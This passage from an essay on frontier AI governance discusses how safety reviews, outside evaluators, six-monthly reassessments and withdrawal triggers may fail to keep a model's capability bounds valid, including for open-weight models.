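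OpenAI has since begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. Reviews at these points would catch a model that had become more capable during training but not, by themselves, a scaffold or simulator that someone else published a month after release.

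OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and leaves it to rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Investigations are a lagging indicator because they find influence operations that are already under way.

### What monitoring can miss

A bound can stop holding without visible signs of trouble. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes this problem in aviation, where a system's measured performance can improve without harmful effects even after parts of its safety argument have become invalid. Similarly, a year without a known AI influence campaign is weak evidence that a persuasion bound still holds.

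Evaluators also can't see improvements that people keep private. Goemans and colleagues note that some actors have reasons not to disclose improvements, and recommend conservative thresholds to guard against this. The gap between public and private ability may be large. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never become public. Evaluators who track only published results would underestimate the best available method by an unknown amount.

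Outside evaluators are starting to get some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so nobody has yet used this access to check a capability bound. The access also wouldn't reveal what a trading firm or an intelligence agency had built on top of the same model.

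Even when the information is public, evaluation can come too late. Under EU rules, OpenAI commits to reassessing the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Microsoft's interval was also six months. If METR's higher estimate of the pace of progress is right, a one-year buffer now lasts only four months, and a six-monthly check could come two months after it runs out. Triggers tied to events help, but a survey experiment takes weeks to organise, and customers can use a new scaffold the day it appears.

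A trigger is also useless if the developer ignores it. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, since companies have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement came out nearly two months later, while OpenAI was competing intensely with Anthropic for business customers. But OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.1 Astra, and withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would cost more. In Stelling and colleagues' review, OpenAI's promise to halt development did not cover withdrawing a deployed model, Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, and xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Publishing numerical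 triggers in advance would not remove the incentive to ignore them, but it would let outsiders see when a company had done so.

The emergency protocol doesn't work for a model with public weights, because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that such a model needs a more future-proof safety case. Monitoring could still show that a bound had failed, and people could then prepare for the consequences, but nobody could restore the bound by recalling the model. An expiry date is also meaningless, because people will still be using the weights after it passes. The developer would have to show before release that the bound holds under any fine-tuning, verifier or scaffold that people might apply for as long as they use the model.

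Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Even if a developer has kept a model's weights private, withdrawing the model after its bound fails may therefore delay wide access to the same ability by only about a year.
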